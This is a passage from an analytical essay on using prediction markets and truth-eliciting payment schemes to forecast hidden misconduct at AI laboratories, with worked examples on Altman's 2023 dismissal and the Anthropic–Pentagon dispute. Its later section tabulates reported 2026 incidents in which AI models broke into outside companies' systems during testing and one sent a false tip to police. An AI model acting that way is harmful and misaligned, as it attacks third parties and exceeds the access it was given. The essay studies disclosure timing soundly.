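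A 2022 study by Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic was less encouraging. According to Lehmann, truth-serum payments did not change what people said about their health, well-being or knowledge of languages. People offered these payments were slightly less likely to keep an answer the survey had preselected. Perhaps most people had no reason to lie about these subjects.

Employees of an AI laboratory have reasons to lie about misconduct. The closest existing study is *Measuring the prevalence of questionable research practices with incentives for truth telling* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012), an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists. The incentives led more of them to admit to questionable practices, especially the less defensible ones. But the survey also asked what share of offenders would admit to the practice, and Lehmann objects that researchers who expect some people to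 lie can't rely on a method that rewards honesty only if everyone else is honest.

These studies mostly asked people about themselves, but there is little evidence on whether the truth serum improves forecasts. In one study of American football games, participants who called themselves extremely knowledgeable made slightly worse forecasts than media experts.

### A market that settles itself

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that collects probabilities and combines them into one forecast. Forecasters report in turn, and each sees all the earlier reports. After every report, the market stops with a fixed probability. The last few forecasters get a flat fee. Everyone else is paid by how much they moved the forecast towards the final one. If the final forecast is *r*, a forecaster who changes the forecast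 from *old* to *new* gets

*r* × ln(*new* ÷ *old*) + (1 − *r*) × ln[(1 − *new*) ÷ (1 − *old*)]

Suppose the forecast starts at 20%. Three people report 40%, 30% and 50% in turn, and then the market stops. To keep the example short, only the last person gets the flat fee.

- The first forecaster moved it from 20% to 40% and gets 0.5 × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.20) + 0.5 × ln(0.60 ÷ 0.80) = 0.347 − 0.144 = 0.203.
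- The second moved it from 40% to 30% and gets 0.5 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.40) + 0.5 × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.60) = −0.144 + 0.077 = −0.067.

If each unit is worth $100, the first forecaster gains about $20 and the second loses about $7. In a market with a verified outcome, *r* in the same formula would be 1 or 0. Here *r* is the final forecast, which is used in place of the outcome because the last forecaster has seen everyone else's reports and so should know the most.

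The flat fee exists because forecasters near the end could otherwise profit by misleading the last one. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the forecast stands at 50% and the second-to-last forecaster's evidence could justify only 49% or 99%, and in fact justifies 49%. If the last forecaster knows almost nothing, they will more or less copy the report before theirs. An honest report of 49% then earns the second-to-last forecaster about nothing, while a false report of 99% earns about 0.64, or $64.

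A lie works less well if many people with their own evidence report after it. The number needed depends mainly on how good their evidence is. The employees' signs appear 60% of the time if managers hid a test and 10% of the time if they didn't. With evidence like this, the paper's formula guarantees that honesty pays best once the final forecaster has 23 further independent pieces. If the signs appeared 30% and 20% of the time, the guarantee would require about 660.

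An organiser who wants 73 reports on average and pays a flat fee for the last 23 would stop the market with a probability of 1 in 73 after each report. Such a market has a 27% chance of stopping within its first 23 reports, in which case nobody is paid for accuracy. An organiser with 23 trusted forecasters could have them report last instead.

Collusion is less attractive here than in peer prediction. If everybody repeats the same number, nobody after the first forecaster moves the forecast, so the later forecasters earn nothing. But one variant pays people sooner by comparing each report with one a fixed number of steps later. If that number is even, forecasters who alternate between 0% and 100% can all earn unlimited amounts.

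### Would it work on a laboratory's secret?

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to lie. The proof assumes that forecasters start from the same probability, are rational, care only about their average payment, and have evidence that is independent given the truth. It also requires enough forecasters, each with at least some evidence. A forecasting site could use the market to ask, for example, whether a laboratory hid a failed safety test before its last launch.

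The forecasters probably won't start from the same probability. A critic of the laboratory might start at 20% and an admirer at 5%. If both see a sign that is six times as likely if managers hid a test than if they didn't, the critic should report 60% and the admirer 24%. Someone who assumes that everyone started at 20% will think the admirer saw almost no evidence. Lehmann notes that in published datasets, people often start from very different estimates.

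People also care about risk, not only their average payment. A forecaster who moves the forecast from 50% to 1% loses $387 at the scale used above if it finishes at 99%. A cautious person might therefore report 20% instead of 1%, even with strong evidence. For an employee, the risk of being fired could matter far more than any payment.

Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, looked for payments that would encourage even cautious people to be honest, by making honesty at least as likely as lying to reach any given score. They found that no existing method achieved this without strong assumptions, and designed one that does when each person's evidence can take only two values, such as seeing a sign or not. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* tested a similar guarantee for rankings, using simulations and existing human rankings of ten kinds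 of sushi. Honest answers generally scored best, but the people who ranked the sushi weren't being paid this way, so the test can't show how people would respond to these payments.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet, because most outsiders read the same leaks. Suppose a leaked email is six times as likely to appear if managers hid a test as if they didn't. Reading it should raise a 20% estimate that they hid one to 60%. If three forecasters read the same email, and each treats the earlier forecasts as separate evidence, the final forecast rises to 98%.

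Careful forecasters would realise that they had all read the same email and stop at 60%. The model allows for information that everyone knows is shared. But then the last forecaster knows no more than the first, so if the email is a forgery, the market will still finish at 60% and whoever first raised the forecast will make money.

An employee who knows the email is a forgery might lower the forecast from 60% to 5%. If later forecasters don't believe the employee and return it to 60%, the employee loses $114, while leaving the forecast alone would have cost nothing. Ordinary prediction markets also rely on most of these assumptions, but in those markets the employee would be paid if the truth came out.

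The pool is also likely to be too small. If eight people know about the test, the market can't collect 23 well-informed independent reports. It could recruit hundreds of outsiders, but those with no evidence of their own don't count towards the 23. On this question, the final forecast would mostly summarize how people interpreted the same few news stories.

### Predicting a panel of good forecasters

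Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters for predicting the forecasts of a separate group with a good track record. It still rewards agreement, but a forecaster who expects that group to be accurate has a reason to look for the truth.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather, about four weeks ahead. One group competed for accuracy prizes, another competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a lottery. The table gives each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

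| What the prizes rewarded | Median error |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Nothing (lottery) | −0.34 |

The first two groups were almost equally accurate, and both beat the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than paying for accuracy. This is the best evidence for any method in this section because it comes from a large randomised trial with real forecasts. But Lehmann points out that participants were predicting superforecasters, whom they probably expected to be much closer to the truth than themselves. They might have behaved differently when predicting one another.

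In a second study, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but that doesn't show they were right. In August 2020, their median forecast for that year was 280,000 deaths if policy didn't change. The reported total was just under 379,000. Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief.

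The method can also discourage people from using private information. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. Large teams help when the fact is in an obscure article, but not when it is a laboratory's secret. If each person has a 0.1% chance of finding the secret, there is a 95% chance that they all miss it, and a forecaster who knows the secret does better by ignoring it.

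### Choice-matching and other tests

Choice-matching pairs a question that can't be checked with one that can. People earn money partly for their own answer to the checkable question and partly for the answers given to it by others who agreed with them on the uncheckable one. For example, a group could ask whether a laboratory hid a test and whether a regulator will fine it next year. Someone who suspects a hidden test and thinks a fine is likely should want to be grouped with others who think the same.

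Choice-matching requires people to see the two answers as related. Lehmann describes a 2022 study by Zawojska and Krawczyk, who asked Warsaw residents what they would pay for new solar panels and how much of 1,000 zloty they would give to reforestation. In a separate survey, only 54% of people expected the two amounts to rise together, and 25% expected the opposite. Choice-matching raised the amounts people said they would pay for the panels, but nobody knew the true amounts, so the study can't show whether it made people more honest. Participants given choice-matching also said they understood the task less well.

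A set of markets on whether psychology experiments would replicate is sometimes cited in favour of markets that pay out at their own final prices, but it provides almost no evidence of how people trade when they know that no result is coming. The traders expected the real results to decide their winnings. The replications took much longer than planned, so the organisers paid traders at the final prices instead. No trader objected, and the markets correctly predicted 75% of the replication results.

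In two experiments, researchers did tell traders that the closing price would decide their payments. In a 2020 study by Ahlstrom-Vij, such markets estimated the share of black balls in an urn as accurately as ordinary ones, but many participants failed a comprehension check and may not have noticed the difference. In an earlier study with 78 people, self-settling markets did slightly worse than an ordinary market, and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions. Neither study used the flat fees and spacing proposed by Srinivasan and colleagues, who call empirical tests the most important next step for their design.

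More recent work has tested simpler methods. In a 2025 study by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, participants guessed which of two boxes the researchers had chosen, and could do extra unpaid work to see a marble from the chosen box. People betting on one another's answers did more of this work than people paid a flat fee, but less than people betting on the true answer. The researchers fully explained the payments and never hinted that honesty was best, so this is better evidence that the payment method itself changed behaviour. But in another study that year, a very similar method had no effect on honesty.

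A 2025 study by Atanasov and colleagues is more relevant to forecasting AI disasters because it covered unlikely events. Scoring people against a combination of other forecasts made their estimates more accurate than offering no incentive, and worked about as well as scoring them against the outcomes.

Researchers have also applied these ideas to AI systems. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, rewarding an answer for how much it helps predict other models' answers. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes markets in which traders submit evidence, a language model judges it, and the evidence settles the market. Such a market could at least show why a price moved. But neither method produces evidence about facts that remain secret.

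### What a research group could use now

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods and concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend any of them yet. The alternative, paying people for their time and simply asking for their forecasts, often works well, so a group that wants a more elaborate method should test it against this one.

For forecasts that rest mostly on public information, reciprocal scoring is the most reasonable choice. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, argues for using it on existential risk questions that are hard to score objectively. A group could recruit a panel with a good record on AI questions that have already resolved, keep its members anonymous, and include some questions that will resolve within months. If the forecasters do badly on those, there is little reason to trust their other forecasts.

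Checking a few answers at random would be better still, where possible. Suppose a group asks forecasters about misconduct at ten laboratories, and an auditor will investigate one of them, chosen at random. The group can pay for accuracy on that one, and forecasters have a reason to be honest about all ten because they don't know which will be investigated. If the group instead waits for leaks and can pay only when misconduct comes to light, forecasters do best by reporting a 100% chance of misconduct every time.

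The truth serum is better suited to an anonymous survey of a laboratory's staff about their own conduct, as in the survey of psychologists. It would need a large staff and payments that don't reveal who said what, such as gifts to charity. The group would also have to decide how much to explain about the payments. It would be untrue to say that honesty always pays best, since that depends on what others do. But a full explanation can also cause errors. In *Belief Elicitation*, a study of a standard scoring rule, detailed information about the payments led to error rates above 40%, even though participants knew the correct probability.

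The self-resolving market isn't ready for questions about secret conduct. A group could first test it on ordinary AI questions that will resolve in a few months, pay forecasters before telling them the results, and compare its accuracy with that of an ordinary market on the same questions.

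## The markets on Sam Altman's dismissal, worked through

OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023. The board claimed that he "was not consistently candid" with it but gave no examples (Robison, 2023, *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*). People on Manifold and Polymarket were soon betting on whether Altman would return, why the board had dismissed him, and whether the dismissal had made AI less dangerous.

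It was clear within a week whether Altman was coming back. Evidence about the board's reasons emerged over the next two and a half years, much of it in court. Nobody can observe how dangerous AI would have become if the board had not dismissed him.

### Five days of prices

The Manifold prices below come from Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023) and from comments under a forum post, *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* (Larks, 2023). The Polymarket prices come from two CoinDesk news reports, *OpenAI CEO Drama Makes a Market for Blockchain Betters* and *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar*.

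| Date (2023) | Event | Price |
|---|---|---|
| September to 16 November | Some directors discuss Altman in secret | Manifold's market on Altman remaining chief executive holds steady |
| Friday 17 November | The board dismisses Altman and makes Mira Murati, the technology chief, interim chief executive | The same market collapses |
| 18–19 November | Reports spread that Altman may return or start a rival company | Manifold: 50% that he returns, 38% that he starts another AI company |
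| Sunday night, 19 November | The board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, former head of the video site Twitch | Polymarket: about 10 cents that Altman returns |
| Monday 20 November | About 500 of some 700 employees call on the board to resign | 18 cents around midday, then 48 to 53 cents in the afternoon |
| Tuesday 21 November | The board and Altman agree terms for his return | 55 cents before the deal |

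### No warning before the dismissal

Manifold's market on whether Altman would remain chief executive had been open since September. The chart embedded in Astral Codex Ten's article seemed to show his chances falling gradually from October, as if somebody had been leaking, but the price on Manifold's own site was steady until the day of the dismissal. Scott Alexander attributed the difference to a display bug. Anyone using a chart as evidence of a leak should check it on the original platform.

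A lot of information could have leaked. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he says he sent a 52-page memo to the three independent directors. He used a disappearing email because he worried about leaks, and he kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

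So four directors knew, and probably Murati, who had supplied most of the memo's screenshots. In the earlier example, there was only a 2.5% chance that any of five people who knew a secret would bet on it. The people who knew about the dismissal also had little time to bet. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* reports that once the board had a majority for dismissal, it moved quickly so that Altman wouldn't find out first.

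The steady price in this one market is modest evidence that boardroom secrets rarely reach prices. Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that such secrets move the price beforehand 60% of the time or only 5% of the time. The chance of a steady price before a real dismissal is 40% in the first case and 95% in the second. After seeing one, the reader should be about 70% confident that such secrets rarely reach the price.

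Even 70% is probably too high, because the market used play money. A director who might risk a career for real money has little reason to do so for mana, so the price would probably have stayed steady either way.

The collapse doesn't prove that the earlier price was wrong, either, because a single outcome can't show whether a market is calibrated.

### Would he return?

Polymarket's contract would pay YES if Altman resumed his role as chief executive by the end of 31 December. Official statements from OpenAI and Altman, together with a consensus of credible reporting, would settle the contract. OpenAI's board and its executives were at odds that weekend, so "official statements from OpenAI" could have meant statements from either. But Altman's return would have been public, and both sides would have had to agree that it had happened. The price therefore needed almost no correction for the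 wording, and with six weeks to run, it needed little for the time traders' money would be tied up.

Questions about someone's job aren't always this clear. A trader commenting on Manifold's *Will Ilya Sutskever still lead OpenAI's Superalignment team* quoted a January 2024 Axios interview in which Altman said he wasn't sure of the "exact status" of Sutskever's employment. A contract on whether Sutskever still worked at OpenAI might have been hard to resolve that month.

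By 21 November, traders had bet $210,579 on Altman's return. The final total was about $367,000, from 225 traders making 1,710 transactions, which is small for such a widely covered story.

The price mostly followed the news. It fell to about 10 cents when Bloomberg reported Shear's appointment, before the employees revolted. Their letter was public by Monday morning in the US, yet the contract still traded at 18 cents at one point around midday. Traders either took hours to see how much the letter mattered or doubted that the board would give in.

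The price did move ahead of one news story, reaching about 50 cents by Monday afternoon, before Bloomberg reported that evening on intensive negotiations over Altman's possible return. This looks more like traders reading a public letter well than acting on a leak. The market was still close to even on the day of the deal, so it was useful as a sign that the outcome was very uncertain, but it gave little indication of which outcome was more likely.

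The traders had probably changed their minds a lot. Under Manski's assumptions, a price of 10 cents is consistent with an average belief between 1% and 19%, and a price of 55 cents with one between 30% and 80%. These ranges don't overlap, so the average belief differed between the two prices, though new traders with different views may account for some of the change.

A second contract, with much less money in it, would pay out if Shear was chief executive at the end of the week. It traded at 68 cents when the contract on Altman's return was at 55. That left at most a 32% chance that Altman would be back in charge by the weekend, so at least 23 of the 55 points reflected a later return. Together, the two prices showed that traders expected the standoff to last, but the board gave in that same day.

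The contract last traded at 99.9 cents. Metaculus' *Will Sam Altman return to OpenAI as CEO before 2026?* drew 179 forecasters and ended at 99%. These final figures are weak evidence of foresight, because newspapers had already reported the answer.

A single Brier score for this contract would mean very little. A 10-cent price scores 0.81 and a 55-cent price scores 0.20, so someone could make the market look terrible or fairly good by choosing which day to score. Two other Polymarket contracts from that weekend put the chance of criminal charges against Altman by 30 November at 1% and of him announcing a new company by 24 November at 24%. Neither event happened, but all these contracts depended on the same few days of negotiation, so they aren't independent tests.

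### Two ways to ask why

The most popular Manifold market on why the board had dismissed Altman drew about 1.7 million mana. Its creator let anyone add an answer, and people added near-duplicates such as "for being dishonest" and "for being manipulative". At first, a reader could learn almost nothing from the prices. By 4 December, most of the leading answers were versions of the same explanation, that the board thought Altman had manipulated its members to get rid of one of them, Helen Toner.

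The creator promised to resolve every true answer as true, which rewarded people for being vague. Suppose there is a 70% chance that Altman tried to remove Toner, an 80% chance that he manipulated directors in some way, and a 99% chance that he upset the board. Those answers should trade at 70, 80 and 99 cents. The prices add up to 249 cents, and the most expensive answer is the least informative. Someone submitted the board's phrase about Altman not being consistently candid, and the creator disqualified it.

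A second market offered a fixed list of mutually exclusive answers. As Alexander understood the rules, the creator could divide the payout among them, for example by giving 90% to the attempt to remove a director and 10% to a discovery about artificial general intelligence. A trader who had bought the first answer at 60 cents would then make 30 cents a share. If the creator gave that answer only 40%, the trader would lose 20 cents a share.

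This market was much easier to read. Nearly everyone with a strong position favoured the attempt to remove a director as the reason. But a price of 60 cents could mean either a 60% chance that this was the whole reason or near-certainty that it was 60% of the reason. A fixed list of answers also fails if the true story isn't on it. Alexander points out that all the serious possibilities can then end up under "Other", and somebody has to start a new market.

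Traders on Manifold's *Is the "Game of Thrones" theory of what happened at OpenAI* bet on whether one long account from Reddit was "broadly accurate". According to the account, the directors had achieved their aims and were the main winners. Jonas Vollmer, one of the 18 traders, thought it might be right about everything except the board getting what it wanted, and asked whether to buy YES or NO. Isaac King, who created the market, replied to a similar question that it would depend on which details were wrong. The market can stay open until 2028, and its price of 26% is hard to interpret because traders may have different versions of the story in mind.

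### What came out about the motive

Some explanations for the dismissal looked weak almost immediately. Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive, told staff on 18 November that it had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's finances, safety or security practices. Shear said that the board hadn't removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety.

Then Reuters reported that researchers had written to the board about a dangerous discovery, which other reports linked to Q*, a model that could solve basic mathematics problems. Platformer reported that the board had never received such a letter. By 4 December, Manifold's traders thought that Q* existed but had played no part in the dismissal. They seem to have been right, although they could have learned this from Platformer. Newspapers had covered the dispute between Altman and Toner by 21 November, so the markets that settled on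 it were again following the news.

OpenAI commissioned a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which reported in March 2024. According to the findings quoted in *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*, the board had acted within its discretion but without a full inquiry, and Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings mostly concern whether the dismissal was justified, and a board can have a clear reason for a decision it didn't have to make.

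The fullest accounts came from Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding mission. At the 2026 trial, Toner testified that there was "no one single cause". Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, quote her describing a pattern involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) note that she had said some of this on a podcast in 2024, so she didn't invent the account for the trial.

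Tasha McCauley, another former director, told the court that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Murati complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever had described a "consistent pattern of lying" in his memo.

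These accounts agree, but they aren't independent. Sutskever testified that he had relied on Murati for several of the memo's claims and hadn't checked them with the other people involved. He also admitted that he had once supported removing Toner, so the directors' wish to protect her can't be the whole explanation. Altman blamed "misunderstandings" and denied trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, but the outcome didn't depend on why the board had dismissed Altman.

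Traders therefore did well at rejecting Q* and only moderately well at finding the reason. The attempt to remove Toner fits the pattern the directors described, but Toner's testimony suggests that it was one part of a longer history, so a creator dividing the payout in the second market could reasonably give that answer 30% or 80%. The answer that best matches the testimony is that Altman wasn't candid with the board, which the first market's creator disqualified.

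A better question would be about something observable, such as "Will a director who voted for the dismissal say publicly by the end of 2026 that the attempt to remove Toner was the main reason?" Toner's testimony would count towards NO. The price would forecast what directors say rather than why they voted for the dismissal, but traders would agree on what they were betting on.

### Did the dismissal reduce AI risk?

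Within hours of the dismissal, Vollmer opened a Manifold market titled *In a year, will we think that Sam Altman leaving OpenAI reduced AI risk?* It attracted 526 traders and about 200,000 mana. Vollmer planned to poll people he trusted on the subject, with the options "reduced" and "increased", and resolve the market to the majority view. He later clarified that the question covered the whole chain of events set off by the board's decision, so the market would still apply if Altman returned.

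Traders asked whom Vollmer would poll. He said he might survey people at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that hosts many AI safety researchers, "or something like that". One trader sold 1,213 mana of NO shares and commented that they agreed with another trader's pessimism but didn't know who would be in the poll. Someone else asked whether "AI risk" meant extinction or everyday harms, since the dismissal could have reduced one and increased the other.

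The people polled would also have to imagine what would have happened without the dismissal, so they could agree on everything that did happen and still vote differently. Alexander saw a strong case that the dismissal had backfired, since Altman was back and AI companies were now more hostile to people worried about safety. But if Altman would otherwise have taken control of the board, the new board might count as an improvement.

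In 2024, after Sutskever had left to start another company, the market stood at 20%. It could have been that low even if many people thought the dismissal had helped. If 40% of a large community thought so, a random poll of 25 members would produce a majority for "reduced" only about 15% of the time.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026

In February 2026, the Pentagon announced that it would label Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, a "supply chain risk". Anthropic had refused to drop restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Both sides argued in public, so outsiders had much more information than they'd had before Altman's dismissal.

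Even so, a seemingly simple question proved hard to settle. One answer in Manifold's *What will happen between Anthropic and the Pentagon?* (2026), a market with 68 traders, was that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tweeted that the designation was effective immediately, and the answer resolved YES. Anthropic then said the Pentagon hadn't formally adopted the designation. The market's creator asked moderators to undo the resolution and ruled that only a report of the legal paperwork would count.

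Accrue's *Anthropic's "supply chain risk" designation removed by...?* dates the formal designation to 5 March. Even a delay of about a week could have decided a contract with a deadline at the end of February.

Accrue also reproduces the rules of a Polymarket contract on whether anyone will remove the label. A final court ruling against the label counts as removal, but a temporary block doesn't. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody removes the label by the deadline and a separate 30% chance that a court has suspended it by then. The contract should trade near 10 cents, although there is a 40% chance that the label won't be in force. Only about $14,000 had gone into this contract.

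Polymarket's *Will Anthropic make a deal with the Pentagon by...?* (2026) had more traders than the market on Altman's return but didn't attract more money. It drew 777 traders and $115,000 in volume across several deadlines, or about $150 per trader, compared with about $1,600 per trader in the Altman market. Its rules are far longer and exclude, for example, continued use of Claude during a six-month phase-out and a court victory that doesn't restore the contract. The April version resolved NO.

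The most useful prices concerned the consequences for Anthropic. After the Pentagon's announcement, the chance on Polymarket that Anthropic's valuation would reach $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%. Astral Codex Ten attributes the recovery partly to the label's legal scope, which seemed to cover only work on military contracts, not all of a contractor's business with Anthropic. Alexander wrote that he wouldn't otherwise have considered that the dispute might barely harm the company. By May, Polymarket was listing a contract on whether Anthropic's valuation would reach $3 trillion, so the traders who expected little damage to the company's value appear to have been right.

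## Contracts on AI incidents and the delay before disclosure

An AI company's accidents can stay hidden for months. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during a security test in May 2026. Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them. A contract on whether Google would confirm such a break-in by 30 June would have resolved NO even though the break-ins had already happened, while the same contract with a December deadline would have resolved YES.

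A deadline can have the same effect when a contract's title doesn't mention confirmation. Strategy sold bitcoin before the Polymarket contract's 31 May deadline but didn't disclose the sale until 1 June. Cross reports in *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* that the $175 million contract resolved against traders who had bought YES, after a late clarification. According to Value the Markets' *Polymarket Faces Manipulation Allegations Over Bitcoin Betting Dispute*, Polymarket's reason was that Strategy hadn't confirmed the sale within the contract's window.

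### What happened in 2026, and when it came out

The table lists cases from 2026 in which an AI company's model took unauthorised action against an outside organisation or sent it false information.

| Incident | Happened | Company found out | Became public | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | 8–13 July | 19–20 July | 16 July (the break-in), 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
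| Claude models break into three organisations' systems | April at the earliest | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | 9 September | Anthropic |
| A Meta model breaks into another company's systems | Probably by late July | Probably late July | 5 August | Meta |
| Gemini breaks into three companies' systems | May | Late July | 18 September | Google |
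| Claude sends a false tip to a Philadelphia police website | 18 July | By 7 October | 9 October | Anthropic and the police |

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in, but OpenAI didn't yet know that the agent was its own. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted the company as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected its data. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) said so publicly on 21 July. A contract on whether any AI agent would break into a company could therefore have paid out five days before one that named OpenAI.

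Sources differ even on when the attack started. OpenAI's report dates the main part of the attack from 8 July, while the timeline in Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) starts on 9 July. Preparations went back to May.

Most of the delay in Anthropic's cases passed before anyone had noticed the break-ins. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began searching its records on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure. It found three cases by the next day and published them six days later. The two affected organisations it reached hadn't noticed either. So for months no insider could have traded on the break-ins, and there was no reason for a price to reflect them.

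Irregular, the outside firm that ran the tests in the Google, Meta and Anthropic break-ins, told Sabin that it had notified the relevant laboratories in late July. People at Google and Irregular therefore knew about the Google break-in for about seven weeks before the public did.

In the Meta case, the outcome of a contract that ended on 5 August could have depended on which time zone its rules used. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* is timestamped 11:50 p.m. on Wednesday 5 August in New York, when it was already Thursday in London. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, dates Meta's statement to Thursday.

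Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also reported an incident from its own testing on 4 August. The institute said publicly that it had contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. That is fast, but a contract's deadline runs from the event, and the agents' activity had begun some time before the discovery.

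### The cases nobody has disclosed

The table can include only incidents that became public. The news site The Decoder reports that METR, an independent evaluation organisation, had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Many were probably less serious than the ones above, but they suggest that counting headlines is a poor way to estimate how many incidents occurred.

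LawAI, a legal research organisation, describes the Hugging Face attack as the first known autonomous cyber incident by systems not yet available to the public. The word "known" matters because Anthropic's January case, which involved an early version of a model, happened about six months earlier, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

The number of serious cases still hidden probably depends on how hard each company looks. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed one of the four break-ins. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case at least as severe. That is decent evidence that few remain in those records, but weak evidence about companies that haven't made a comparable search. Google's confirmation came only after a newspaper had the story, so it is quite possible that some cases would never come out without a leak.

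### How much a deadline cuts off

Suppose that every incident eventually comes out, and that the delay before disclosure follows an exponential distribution with a mean of *L* months. An undisclosed incident then has the same chance of coming out in the next week, however old it is. The chance that it comes out within *x* months is 1 − e^(−*x*/*L*).

A contract runs for *T* months and pays YES if an incident both happens and is public by the end. An incident that happens after *t* months has *T* − *t* months left to come out. If it is equally likely to happen at any time in the window, the chance of confirmation is the average of 1 − e^(−(*T* − *t*)/*L*) over all values of *t* from 0 to *T*. That average is

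1 − (*L* ÷ *T*) × (1 − e^(−*T*/*L*))

If incidents are equally likely at any time in the contract window and disclosure delays are exponentially distributed with a mean of three months, about 75% of incidents during a one-year contract would be disclosed before it closes (1 − 0.25 × (1 − e⁻⁴)). For a three-month contract, the share falls to about 37% (1 − (1 − e⁻¹)). Most of the missed incidents happen late in the window, when little time is left for disclosure.

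| Length of contract | Mean delay of 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 37% | 15% | 8% |
| 3 months | 68% | 37% | 21% |
| 6 months | 83% | 57% | 37% |
| 1 year | 92% | 75% | 57% |

The chance of an incident is the price divided by the chance that an incident would be confirmed. This is the formula from the section on contract wording, ignoring false confirmations. A price of 10 cents on the three-month contract implies a 27% chance of an incident (0.10 ÷ 0.37), while the same price on the one-year contract implies 13%. A 2% chance of a false confirmation would lower the 27% to 23%.

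Dividing the price by the chance of confirmation also assumes at most one incident, which is a bad assumption after 2026. If incidents happen independently at a steady rate, the expected number is −ln(1 − price) ÷ (chance of confirmation), and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−expected number). At 10 cents, this lowers the estimate only from 27% to 25%. At 60 cents, division gives an impossible 163%, while these formulas give 2.5 expected incidents and a 92% chance of at least one.

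### Is three months a reasonable delay?

Five of the cases in the table have a known month. If we use the middle of the month where there is no exact date, the company's part became public after about 0.4 months for OpenAI, 2.7 for the Philadelphia tip, 3.5 for Anthropic's April case, 4.1 for Google and 7.8 for Anthropic's January case. The average is 3.7 months, so three months is a fair round number, if slightly optimistic.

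An average disclosure delay calculated in December 2026 is probably too short because it leaves out the longest delays. For example, an incident from March 2026 that will be disclosed in 2028 isn't in the sample yet.

The assumption of a constant chance of disclosure is also wrong for these cases, because one disclosure led to another. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, and Irregular's notices reached several laboratories at about the same time. The chance that any of these break-ins would be disclosed in a given week was close to zero before July and high in the weeks that followed. Confirmations will probably arrive in clusters, so the 37% for a three-month contract, which averages quiet and busy quarters, is much too high for a quiet quarter and too low for a busy one.

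The five 2026 cases give a rough check. Only one, the attack on Hugging Face, became public in the same calendar quarter it happened. Three happened in the first half of the year, and none of those was public by 30 June, so a contract with that deadline would have correctly resolved NO.

Some contracts count any disclosure within the window, however old the incident. Between July and September 2026, for example, companies disclosed incidents from January, April, May and July. If incidents and disclosures have been running at steady rates, old incidents disclosed during the window roughly offset new ones disclosed after it, so the delay has little effect on the count. This makes the contract's price a better guide to how often incidents happen, though it is less useful for judging whether a new one will happen before the deadline.

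### Adding the incidents that never come out

If a share *s* of incidents never becomes public, the chance of confirmation falls to (1 − *s*) times its earlier value. Here is what a 10-cent price implies with a mean delay of three months for the rest, again assuming at most one incident:

| Share never disclosed | Three-month contract | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27% | 13% |
| 30% | 39% | 19% |
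| 50% | 54% | 27% |
| 70% | 91% | 44% |

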